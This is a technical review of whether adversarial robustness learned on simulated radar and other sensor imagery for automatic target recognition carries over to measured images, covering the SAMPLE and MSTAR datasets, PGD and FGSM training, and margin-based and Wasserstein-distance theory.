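# Adversarial robustness learned on simulated imagery and tested on measured sensor data

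## What it means for robustness to carry over from simulation to measurement

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software identifies the type of object in a sensor image, such as a T-72 tank in a radar image taken from an aircraft. Current recognizers are typically neural networks, which need thousands of labeled examples, and labeled images of military vehicles are scarce. Developers therefore often train on simulated images, which a computer calculates from a 3D model of the object and a model of the sensor. They then run the recognizer on measured images, which a real sensor recorded. Because the two kinds of image differ, accuracy tends to be lower on the measured images. Engineers call both the difference and the resulting loss of accuracy the simulation-to-measurement gap.

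A very slight change to an image, computed for the purpose, can also make a neural network misidentify an object it had identified correctly. Developers can train a network to withstand such changes. If the training images are simulated, does this resistance hold on measured images, and does it shrink by more than ordinary accuracy does?

### Why developers train on simulated images

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that a vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, so a training set needs finely spaced headings all the way around. The image also changes with the radar's frequency, bandwidth and noise, with the ground under the vehicle, and with the vehicle's configuration, as when turrets turn, doors open, or crews add or remove fuel tanks. There are too many combinations to measure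 them all. Cost alone would make that impractical, according to DSIAC's *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article from a US defense information center about a set of matched simulated and measured radar images. Simulation can supply the missing images, but they depend on the simulator's assumptions.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes gathered along the flight path into one image. It works at night and through cloud, and metal objects stand out. Solving the field equations rigorously takes too long for tens of thousands of images, so practical simulators approximate. Salsa, the simulator in the 2026 paper, shoots rays at a 3D mesh, follows their bounces, calculates the field that the last surface sends back, and then adds the blur and noise of the real sensor. It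 produces 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares Salsa with MOCEM, an older program that searches the mesh for the shapes that dominate radar echoes, such as plates and corners, and computes each return from a formula. Leaving effects out of a simulation can greatly reduce accuracy on measured images. When the 2026 team left out the echoes that bounce between vehicle and ground, their recognizer scored 77.93% on MSTAR, a public collection of measured radar images with ten vehicle types in its standard test. With a well-chosen rough ground in the simulation, it scored 86.42%.

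Electro-optical images are camera pictures, mostly in visible light, and developers simulate them with 3D rendering, much as film studios do. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) used the free 3D program Blender to make 2,250 renderings of 15 vehicle types, varying the viewpoint, distance, surface texture and vehicle configuration. They also collected 959 real photographs from the web and used 449 of them as the test set. Another program, DIRSIG, simulates the physics more closely by modeling how light leaves each surface and travels to a sensor that the user designs. *Algorithms for Semantic Segmentation of Multispectral Remote Sensing Imagery using Deep Learning* (2017) describes a DIRSIG scene cut into 4.7 million training patches.

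Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off, so a simulator has to model temperature. Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis*, describe the usual steps. The program builds a 3D scene and calculates each surface's temperature from sunlight, surroundings and internal heat. It then converts temperature and material into radiated energy, subtracts what the atmosphere absorbs, and models the lens and detector. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, used a simpler method, placing glowing drones made in Blender in front of backgrounds from an image generator. Their simulated images did not reproduce the uneven heating of real drones or the way real cameras readjust contrast for each scene. For two of the three detector families, training on 20,000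 simulated images alone never beat training on 100 real ones.

### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input x, chosen to make a model err. A norm measures the size of δ, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The most common choice is the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. In an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, a budget of ε = 8 under this norm lets the attacker brighten or darken every pixel by up to 8 levels. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the summed squared changes, and it lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Calling a recognizer robust means little without specifying both the norm and the budget.

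*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such faint changes to the way they add up across many pixels. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixels by a weight and adding up the results, and let m be the average absolute value of the weights. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, each in the direction that pushes the score the same way, moves the score by εmn. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, each pixel moves the score by only 0.0003 on average, but together they move it by 3.

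Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation changes a network's output much less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. Developers routinely vary the sensor noise in their simulators and may hope that training on the resulting images also gives some protection against adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested training with random noise on handwritten digits. The resulting network still misread 86.2% of the adversarial images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial images.

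### Adversarial training and the attacks behind it

Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the network, θ its adjustable weights, x an image and y its true label. The loss L is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep even that worst loss low. E is the average over the training distribution, which for these recognizers consists of simulated images, so the formula does not include measured images.

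Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
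4. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The projection in step 4 takes this simple form for the maximum norm. The developer then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and computes new perturbations for the next batch. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, an adjustment computed at the worst perturbation also improves the outer objective. Real networks do not quite meet its conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. The network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Later methods have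 improved on those figures.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the one-step version. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the best possible perturbation. On the CIFAR-10 network just described, it left accuracy at 56.1%, about ten points higher than PGD did. Using FGSM for training carries a larger risk, because at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to resist FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets the two attacks find similar perturbations, so FGSM is a reasonable substitute.

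Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, so a better attack can only lower it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that the tester does not need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than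 the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the reduction exceeded 10%.

One cause of those inflated figures is that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero when a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, which leaves plain PGD without a direction to step in. A network trained on simulated images will probably give more extreme probabilities on simulated test images than on measured ones. A weak attack would then overstate robust accuracy mainly on the simulated images, making the drop from simulated to measured images look larger than it is.

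### Four accuracies and several ways to compare them

Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, define two losses for any classifier on any distribution of images: a standard loss on the images as they come, and an adversarial loss on the worst allowed version of each. If the loss simply counts errors, subtracting it from 1 gives clean accuracy in the standard case and robust accuracy in the adversarial case. With one distribution of simulated images and one of measured images, that makes four numbers:

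- clean accuracy on simulated test images, C_sim
- robust accuracy on simulated test images, R_sim
- clean accuracy on measured test images, C_meas
- robust accuracy on measured test images, R_meas

All four have to come from the same network, with the same norm, budget and attack. The pixel scaling must also match, because ε is measured in pixel units. The network must not have trained on the simulated test images.

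The absolute drop is the decrease in percentage points from simulated to measured images, C_sim − C_meas for clean accuracy and R_sim − R_meas for robust accuracy. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the corresponding accuracy on simulated images. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy, R/C, is computed separately on simulated and measured images. It cannot exceed 1 because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

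The following recognizer is invented, with round figures for easy arithmetic.

| Invented example | Simulated | Measured | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96% | 72% | 24 points | 25% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 32% | 18 points | 36% |
| Ratio of robust to clean | 0.52 | 0.44 | | |

Robustness fell by 18 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 24, so robustness fell less in absolute terms. Relative to its starting value, however, robustness fell more, by 36% compared with 25% for accuracy. Both comparisons describe the same network on the same images, so whether robustness suffered more depends on the measure used.

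The measures are related, however. Robust accuracy has the larger relative drop exactly when the ratio R/C is lower on measured images than on simulated ones, so those two measures always agree. The absolute drop can disagree with them, but only in one direction. Robust accuracy starts at or below clean accuracy, so if it falls by more points, it must also fall by a larger share. A larger fall in points is therefore the stronger finding. As the table shows, robust accuracy can fall by a larger share without falling by more points, and the range of cases in which this happens widens as C_sim/R_sim grows. That quotient is 1.92 in the invented case and 1.91 in the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, so the invented value is plausible.

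The best measure depends on what the reader needs to know. A commander who expects an adversary to tamper with images needs R_meas itself and the drop in percentage points, which shows how many more targets per hundred the recognizer will get wrong than it did in the simulated tests. A researcher who wants to know whether robustness is more fragile than ordinary recognition is better served by the relative drop or the ratio, because an accuracy that starts at 50% cannot fall by as many percentage points as one that starts at 96%. However, a poor recognizer can also have a high ratio. In a test with ten equally common vehicles, a recognizer that answered "T-72" to every image would have clean and robust accuracies of 10%, and therefore a perfect ratio of 1.

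### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that adversarial training on simulated images "works" on measured ones may mean any of three things.

The claim that robustness carries over may mean that adversarial training on simulated images raises clean accuracy on measured ones. No attacker is involved here, and the perturbations are another way to vary the training data, in the hope that the network will stop relying on details peculiar to the simulator. Camus and colleagues (2026) use adversarial training this way, combining FGSM with random changes of resolution, clutter, noise and target position, and reach 87% on MSTAR. To test the claim, one compares C_meas with and without adversarial training, everything else equal. The result is hard to predict because adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy. In Goodfellow and colleagues' work, it cut the error on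 handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, but a CIFAR-10 architecture that reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training reached 87.3% with adversarial training.

The claim that robustness carries over may also mean that adversarial training on simulated images gives robust accuracy on measured ones. Showing this requires an attack on measured images, and the same attack on an ordinarily trained network for comparison. Camus and colleagues instead attacked simulated test images, as a stand-in for the difference between simulation and reality, and accuracy under attack averaged 93.59%. Their results include clean accuracy on measured images and accuracy under attack on simulated ones, which are not enough to compute a drop of either kind. They also call their recognizers robust, but they mean that accuracy stays steady when the ground under the vehicle changes, which is a useful but different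 property. Wang and colleagues warn that a defense applied in one domain may not transfer well to another, so high accuracy under attack on simulated images is not enough to establish robust accuracy on measured ones.

The remaining claim is that robust accuracy falls more than clean accuracy does. Testing it requires all four numbers and a stated measure of the fall, and it can be true of a recognizer whose robustness carried over rather well. Suppose the invented network above had an ordinarily trained twin with a robust accuracy of 2% on measured images. Adversarial training on simulated images would then have raised robust accuracy on measured images by 30 points, even though more than a third of the robust accuracy was lost between simulation and measurement. The claim can also be false of a network that had almost no robustness to begin with. If a network's robust accuracy falls from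 4% to 3.5% while its clean accuracy falls from 96% to 72%, it has lost a smaller share of its robust accuracy than of its clean accuracy, but an attacker would still defeat it almost every time.

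## Paired radar datasets and how simulated images differ from measured ones

The cleanest way to compare a recognizer's accuracy on simulated and measured images is to pair each measured image with a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same angle. The best-known radar dataset of this kind is SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. Its measured images come from the MSTAR collection.

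### The MSTAR images

The Air Force laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) in the late 1990s. It contains more than 8,000 images of vehicles and 100 larger images of empty ground, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024). The radar could separate points about 0.3 meters apart, and it viewed the vehicles from all sides at several elevation angles (angles above the horizon). In the standard test, researchers train on 3,671 images taken at 17° and test on 3,203 images taken at 15°. Two of the ten vehicle types, the BMP2 and the T72, are each represented by three vehicles with different equipment.

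Networks trained on measured MSTAR images reach accuracies of 95% or more on this test. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, argue that the test is too easy. The training and test sets contain the same individual vehicles in the same configuration, parked in the same places, so a network can use the background as a clue. When they trained networks on only one of the three T72s, accuracy was 93.44% on that tank and 71.59% on the other two. For the BMP2, it fell from 80.45% to 67.65%. These drops occurred without any simulated images, so some of what looks like a simulation-to-measurement gap may come from differences between individual vehicles of the same type.

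### How the SAMPLE team built the pairs

To remove those vehicle differences, the team started with 3D models from the MSTAR program, corrected errors in them and rejected several that lacked detail or major parts. It then posed each model to match one particular vehicle, identified by serial number, using photographs and written notes from the radar flights. DSIAC reports that this was slow work because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 cm. At that scale, the position of a small hatch or a piece of equipment changes the echo.

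A simulator then traced radar rays to the model and back, using approximations that work well when the object is much larger than the wavelength. Finally, the team formed the images with MSTAR's collection settings, pixel spacing and image-formation algorithm.

The public release has 1,345 pairs in ten classes. Five classes are also in the standard MSTAR test (2S1, BMP2, BTR70, T72 and ZSU23-4), and the other five are American vehicles (M1, M2, M35, M60 and M548). The usual split puts the 806 pairs from elevations of 14° to 16° in the training set and the 539 pairs from 17° in the test set. The radar's direction from the vehicle (azimuth) ranges only from 10° to 80°, less than a fifth of the full circle.

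The team also set challenge problems for other researchers. The hardest is to train on simulated images alone and recognize measured ones. Easier versions also allow training on very few measured images from each class, or on measured images of only some classes.

With SAMPLE, a developer can measure all four accuracies by training on the 806 simulated images and testing on the simulated and measured images in the 539 test pairs, with and without an attack. But the test set is small, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way at the 95% level, compared with under 2 points for the 3,203 MSTAR test images. The real uncertainty is larger because images from neighboring angles resemble each other. On SAMPLE, a drop in robust accuracy that is two or three points larger than the drop in clean accuracy could easily be due to chance.

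### What still differs within a pair

The most obvious difference is the ground. The simulator assumes a flat, evenly rough surface with nothing on it, while the real vehicles stood on uneven soil with rocks and plants. The simulated images therefore contain little clutter, meaning echoes from the surroundings. They also have a lower mean brightness and a lower variance than the measured ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in mean to how strongly the ground reflects, and the difference in variance to speckle, the grain produced when many small echoes interfere. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the pairs to study attacks in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, and also found that the simulated and measured images differed in mean and standard deviation.

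The vehicles differ too, despite the careful posing. A vehicle in a radar image is mostly a pattern of bright points, where plates and corners send the signal straight back. Kim and colleagues found that many of these points coincide within a pair but others lie in different places. The 3D models have no dents, dirt or manufacturing variations, and the simulator only approximates the physics. These errors are harder to fix than a missing background because the bright points distinguish one vehicle from another. In the same paper, Kim and colleagues trained a network on randomized simulated images and analyzed it with SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a decision. Encouragingly, on measured images the network relied mainly on strong or large features that also appear in the simulated versions.

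To compare simulated and measured images, the SAMPLE team trained a network on measured images, removed its last layer, and recorded the feature vector, or list of numbers, that it computed for each image of either kind. The team then plotted these vectors as points on a plane using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. Most vehicles formed one cluster containing both kinds of image, but within a cluster the simulated and measured points tended to sit side by side instead of mixing. The plot probably favors the measured images, because the network learned its features from them. Still, it suggests that both kinds of image contain the information needed to recognize the vehicles, and that nothing in training on one kind makes a network place its class boundaries correctly for the other.

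Background and speckle account for at least part of the lost accuracy. Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the … (SAMPLE) challenge problem*, reduced the speckle in both simulated and measured images, rounded the pixel values to fewer levels and transferred clutter between images. These changes brought the two sets closer together in a t-SNE plot, and a network trained without any measured images did better on measured ones.

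Brightness differences also complicate the perturbation budget. Radar echoes vary enormously in strength, so researchers compress them before training. Kim and colleagues first scale the amplitude A to lie between 0 and 1 and then compute

I = log(1 + 1000A) / log(1001)

With a budget of ε = 0.03 on the compressed scale, an attacker can raise a background pixel from an amplitude of 0.01 to about 0.0125, or a bright vehicle echo from 0.8 to about 0.98, a change more than 70 times as large. If the software scales each image by its own brightest point, the same ε can also correspond to different physical changes in the simulated and measured images of a pair.

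### A few measured images make a large difference

In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) varied the share K of SAMPLE training images that were measured rather than simulated. They always tested on measured images.

| Measured share K of the training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | above 90% |
| 0.05 | about 85% |
| 0 | about 50% |

Replacing 90% of the measured images with simulated ones did little harm, but removing the last 5% lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points. In a training set of 806 images, that 5% (K = 0.05) is about 40 measured images, or four per vehicle.

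Sellers, Collins and Jackson (2020), in *Augmenting Simulations for SAR ATR Neural Network Training*, needed even fewer measured images. They altered the simulated images in ways that approximate the differences from measured ones, and reached over 95% accuracy on SAMPLE with 1% measured data in the training set. Without the alterations, accuracy was 89.6%. That is higher than the 85% that Inkawhich and colleagues obtained with five times the share of measured data, so the network and training details clearly matter, which makes accuracies from different papers hard to compare.

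A developer who has even a handful of measured images of each vehicle can avoid much of the loss in clean accuracy. These experiments did not include attacks, so they don't show whether the same handful would also restore robust accuracy. Only a recognizer trained at K = 0 can show whether robustness learned purely in simulation carries over to measured data, because even at K = 0.01 the training set includes some measured images.

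### Is SAMPLE too favorable?

Camus and colleagues (2022) think that SAMPLE makes simulation look better than it would in the field. Its 3D models match the exact vehicles the radar measured, down to their equipment, and an army is unlikely to have such accurate models of an opponent's tanks. Its narrow range of azimuths also leaves out the views from directly in front, behind and the sides, which may be the hardest.

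Their strongest objection is that the SAMPLE team shifted each measured image to put the vehicle exactly where it sits in the simulated counterpart. Aligning a new image this way would require a simulated image of the same vehicle at the same angle, so one would already have to know what the vehicle was. Centering a vehicle without its counterpart is difficult because the radar captures only part of it.

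To find out how much this matters, Camus and colleagues went back to the unshifted measured images and added the other T72 and BMP2 variants from MSTAR. By their count, the 3D models still matched the measured vehicles for 75% of the data, so the test remained fairly easy. They also built a harder test from their own simulations, described below. The table gives some of their results for ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, trained only on simulated images. The first column repeats the figures of Inkawhich and colleagues. Label smoothing trains the network toward probabilities slightly below 1, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

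| Training method | Original SAMPLE test | Modified SAMPLE test | MOCEM images, tested on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.84% | 33.55% | 23.52% |
| Plain, with random shifts | not reported | 38.53% | 43.06% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.09% | 47.87% | 20.34% |
| The same, with random shifts | not reported | 54.84% | 31.42% |

Accuracy roughly halved on the modified test, but the test changed both alignment and vehicle variants, so the totals do not separate their effects. Randomly shifting the training images by up to five pixels recovered some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that alignment was one cause. Even with shifts, the best accuracy on the modified test was 66%, from a combination that included adversarial training.

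The ranking of the methods also changed. Combining label smoothing, noise and dropout added 27 points to the plain network's accuracy on the original SAMPLE test, but on MSTAR it did worse than the plain network. A training method that does best on SAMPLE may therefore do poorly on other data, and there is no obvious reason to expect defenses against attack to be different.

### The MOCEM training set

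For the harder test, Camus and colleagues used MOCEM to simulate the ten vehicles of the standard MSTAR test, based on what a developer would know in practice. They treated the radar as known and reproduced its resolution, noise and pixel spacing. They treated the vehicles as partly known, so they downloaded one ready-made 3D model per type from the internet and gave its surfaces generic materials. They treated the surroundings as unknown and did not try to copy the MSTAR site. They computed 21,600 images in two weeks on two ordinary computers, covering each vehicle every half degree around the full circle at elevations of 16°, 17° and 18°. The test set was the 3,203 measured images from 15°, including the T72 and BMP2 variants.

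Comparing the models with photographs of the real vehicles turned up plenty of errors:

- The D7 bulldozer's blade is raised, while the real one lay on the ground. The model is also 30 cm too long.
- The ZIL131 truck is 40 cm too long and has no front winch or rear bumper.
- The T62's turret has the wrong shape, and its fuel barrel sits too high.
- The T72 has no fuel barrel, and for some variants its turret points the wrong way.
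- Parts at the back of the BTR60 are too high and form corners that produce echoes absent from the measured images.
- The ZSU23-4 carries a log at the back, which the simulation treats as metal.

Several of these errors are at least as large as the radar's 0.3-meter resolution, so they can move echoes into different pixels. The team deliberately kept them because a developer working on foreign vehicles would make similar mistakes without knowing it.

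The low scores on MSTAR probably owe more to the harder conditions than to the MOCEM simulator, since neither MOCEM's images nor SAMPLE's simulations had a consistent advantage in a direct comparison. For this comparison, the team trained the plain network on 386 images from each source, limited to the five shared vehicles and SAMPLE's range of angles, and tested it on the modified SAMPLE images. Networks trained on SAMPLE's simulations scored 35.85% and those trained on MOCEM's scored 43.06%. With random shifts the order reversed, to 49.59% and 36.53% respectively. The choice of simulator still matters somewhat. When Camus and colleagues (2025) later gave MOCEM and Salsa the same 3D models and used the same training method, which includes adversarial training, Salsa's images led to an accuracy 5.77 points higher on MSTAR.

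SAMPLE is the better starting point for finding out why robustness falls. It holds the vehicle, pose and position nearly constant, so a fall in accuracy on it comes mostly from the simulated physics and background. The test from MOCEM images to MSTAR is better for estimating how far robustness would fall in use, because it is closer to what a military user would experience. A fall on this test is harder to explain, since it also includes the effects of wrong 3D models, unfamiliar variants and imperfect centering.

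### Newer datasets

*SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) extends SAMPLE with the rest of the public MSTAR images. Its experiments test whether a recognizer can handle variants of the vehicles it knows and avoid mistaking vehicles outside its library for known ones. This answers part of the criticism about variants, but the extension adds only measured images, without simulated counterparts.

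SAMPLE is still widely used. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists it among open simulated vehicle datasets, along with the older CV Domes (2010) and SARSIM (2017). *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses SAMPLE to test recognition on unfamiliar data because the dataset's simulated and measured images differ so much.

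Newer datasets tend to be larger or more varied, but not paired. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) covers 40 vehicles, many of them civilian, and deliberately places them off-center in the image, which avoids one weakness of SAMPLE, but it has no simulated images. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) uses simulated images of the Boeing 707 and 747 and measured images of four small planes, such as the Cessna 208, at an airport in Shanxi, China. Because the two sets share no aircraft types, a recognizer trained on the simulated images could not correctly identify the planes in the measured ones.

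No paired radar dataset with its own adversarial tests appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Camus and colleagues (2026) came closest, attacking simulated counterparts of the 3,203 MSTAR test images but not the measured images themselves. The simulated images had the same azimuth and elevation as the measured ones and came in nine versions with different ground surfaces.

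## What theory predicts about robustness under a change of data

Few published radar tests include attacks on measured images, so theory is a useful guide to what such attacks might show. Robust accuracy might fall more than clean accuracy, and the simplest way to see why is to consider how far each image is from being misclassified.

### A one-dimensional model

The margin of a correctly classified image is the size, in the attacker's norm, of the smallest perturbation that makes the recognizer misclassify it. For a misclassified image, the margin is minus the size of the smallest perturbation that would correct the answer. Clean accuracy is the share of images with a margin above 0, and robust accuracy is the share with a margin above ε.

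Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then

clean accuracy C = Φ(m/s)

robust accuracy R = Φ((m − ε)/s)

Measured images differ somewhat from the simulated ones a network was trained on, so the network's mean margin on them will usually be lower. In the table, s = ε = 1 and m decreases.

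| Mean margin m | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio R/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 0.59 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 |

When m falls from 2 to 1, clean accuracy falls by 13.6 percentage points and robust accuracy by 34.1. Many images start with margins between 1 and 2. After the shift, the recognizer still classifies them correctly, but an attacker can now cause it to misclassify them. When m falls from 2 to −1, both accuracies fall by just under 82 points. In general, if m starts above ε/2, robust accuracy falls by more than clean accuracy as long as clean accuracy on measured images stays above 1 − R_sim. Here, clean accuracy would have to fall below 15.9% to lose more points than robust accuracy.

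The relative drop is always larger for robust accuracy in this model, however far m falls. The reason is that Φ is log-concave, meaning that the slope of log Φ(z) decreases as z increases. Call that slope g(z). The logarithm of R/C changes with m at the rate

(1/s) · [g((m − ε)/s) − g(m/s)]

Because (m − ε)/s is smaller than m/s, the first slope is larger and the rate is positive. R/C therefore falls whenever m falls, which means robust accuracy drops by a larger fraction than clean accuracy. From m = 2 to m = 1, clean accuracy loses 14% of its value and robust accuracy loses 41%. The logistic distribution has the same property, but heavy-tailed distributions may not.

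The prediction can fail if s changes too. If m = 0.5 and s grows from 1 to 2, clean accuracy falls from 69.1% to 59.9%, but robust accuracy rises from 30.9% to 40.1% because the wider spread leaves more images with margins larger than the budget. Robust accuracy can also fall while clean accuracy stays the same. If measured images had less contrast and every margin halved, m and s would both halve, so clean accuracy would stay at 97.7% while robust accuracy fell from 84.1% to 50.0%.

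The two formulas together give ε/s = Φ⁻¹(C) − Φ⁻¹(R), so one can check whether s has changed. The invented recognizer in the first section has clean and robust accuracies of 96% and 50% on simulated images and 72% and 32% on measured ones, so ε/s is 1.75 in simulation and 1.05 on measured data. The spread of its margins, s, must therefore have grown by about two thirds. If only the mean had shifted, robust accuracy on measured images would have been about 12% instead of 32%.

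The model also fails for a recognizer that gives nearly constant answers. If the invented recognizer answered "T-72" to almost every measured image in the first section's ten-vehicle test, both accuracies would be about 10%, so clean accuracy would have fallen by 90% of its original value and robust accuracy by only 80%. The margins would form two distant clusters, one for the T-72s and one for everything else, which a normal distribution cannot describe. We should therefore expect a moderate shift to reduce robust accuracy by a larger fraction than clean accuracy, but this won't always happen.

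### How much average robustness can change

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit that does not depend on the shape of the margins. They considered a classifier h trained on a proxy distribution D̃, such as simulated images, and used on a real distribution D. Their measure is average robustness, the mean distance from an image to the nearest input that h misclassifies:

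Rob(h, D) = E[ min over x′ with h(x′) ≠ y of d(x, x′) ]

Here y is the true label of x, and d is a distance, such as one of the norms in the first section. An image that h already misclassifies counts as 0.

The limit on how much this average can change is the conditional Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. To compute it, take one class at a time and pair its simulated images with its real ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Then average the result over the classes:

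cwd(D, D̃) = E over y of [ min over pairings of E d(x, x̃) ]

If every class is equally common in both distributions, then for any classifier

|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ cwd(D, D̃)

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a real image x lies at distance 3 from its simulated partner x̃, and the nearest input that h misclassifies lies at distance 5 from x̃. Both images show the same vehicle type, so that input also counts as an error for x, and the nearest error to x is at most 3 + 5 = 8 away. Averaging over all pairs gives one half of the inequality, and swapping the roles of the two distributions gives the other.

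Sehwag and colleagues also showed that no tighter bound holds for every classifier and every pair of distributions. Given a classifier, they designed a shift to reduce its robustness by moving each image part of the way toward its nearest error, and average robustness fell by exactly the conditional Wasserstein distance. They left open whether some training method would do much better than the bound on average.

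They checked the theorem numerically on distributions whose distance they could compute. They drew ten classes from normal distributions in 128 dimensions, trained a small network adversarially, and then altered the means and covariances. The change in average robustness stayed below the bound.

### Experiments with generated images

A second set of experiments used seven image generators trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. One of them, DDPM, is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and the other six are generative adversarial networks. For each generator, the team adversarially trained a ResNet-18 network on one million generated images and no real ones, then attacked it on real test images. They also trained a separate network without perturbations and measured its clean accuracy.

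| Generator | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 94.8% | 53.1% | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 91.2% | 45.0% | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 92.3% | 43.5% | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 92.7% | 39.6% | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 87.4% | 33.7% | 1.30 |
| NDA | 84.9% | 33.4% | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 86.7% | 32.4% | 1.55 |

Between the top and bottom rows, clean accuracy differs by 8.1 points and robust accuracy by 20.7. Robust accuracy therefore depended more on the quality of the training images, as the margin model would suggest. However, the two columns come from different networks and neither includes accuracy on generated test images, so the table does not show how much either accuracy drops when the data change. Clean accuracy was also an imperfect guide to robustness, since E2GAN images led to higher clean accuracy than StyleGAN images but lower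 robust accuracy.

An adversarially trained network reached 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images, less than the one trained on DDPM images. A million good generated images can evidently be more useful for training than a smaller number of real ones. This result gives radar developers little reason to expect the same from a simulator, because DDPM learned from real images like those in the test and a simulator does not.

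The last column, ARC, is a stand-in for the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is hard to estimate from samples. The team trained networks to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbed both. If small perturbations confuse such a network, the two kinds of image are close. ARC adds up how far the network's accuracy exceeds 50% as the attacker is allowed larger perturbations. Ranking the seven generators by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, which the usual measures of image quality did not. A developer with some measured images could use ARC to compare radar simulators.

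### Why the bound may be too loose for radar

The distance d includes every difference between pixels, even those the recognizer doesn't rely on. Simulated SAMPLE images are darker on average than measured ones. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, some background pixel is on average 0.05 darker in the simulated images of each class. Then no pairing of simulated and measured images can bring the average maximum-norm distance below 0.05. A network trained against a budget of ε = 0.03 may have an average robustness of only a few hundredths, so the bound would allow for the loss of all of it. But the network may not lose any robustness if it ignores the brightness of the ground.

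Misplaced echoes loosen the bound further. When an error in a 3D model moves an echo into another pixel, the brightness of both pixels changes by a large fraction of the full range.

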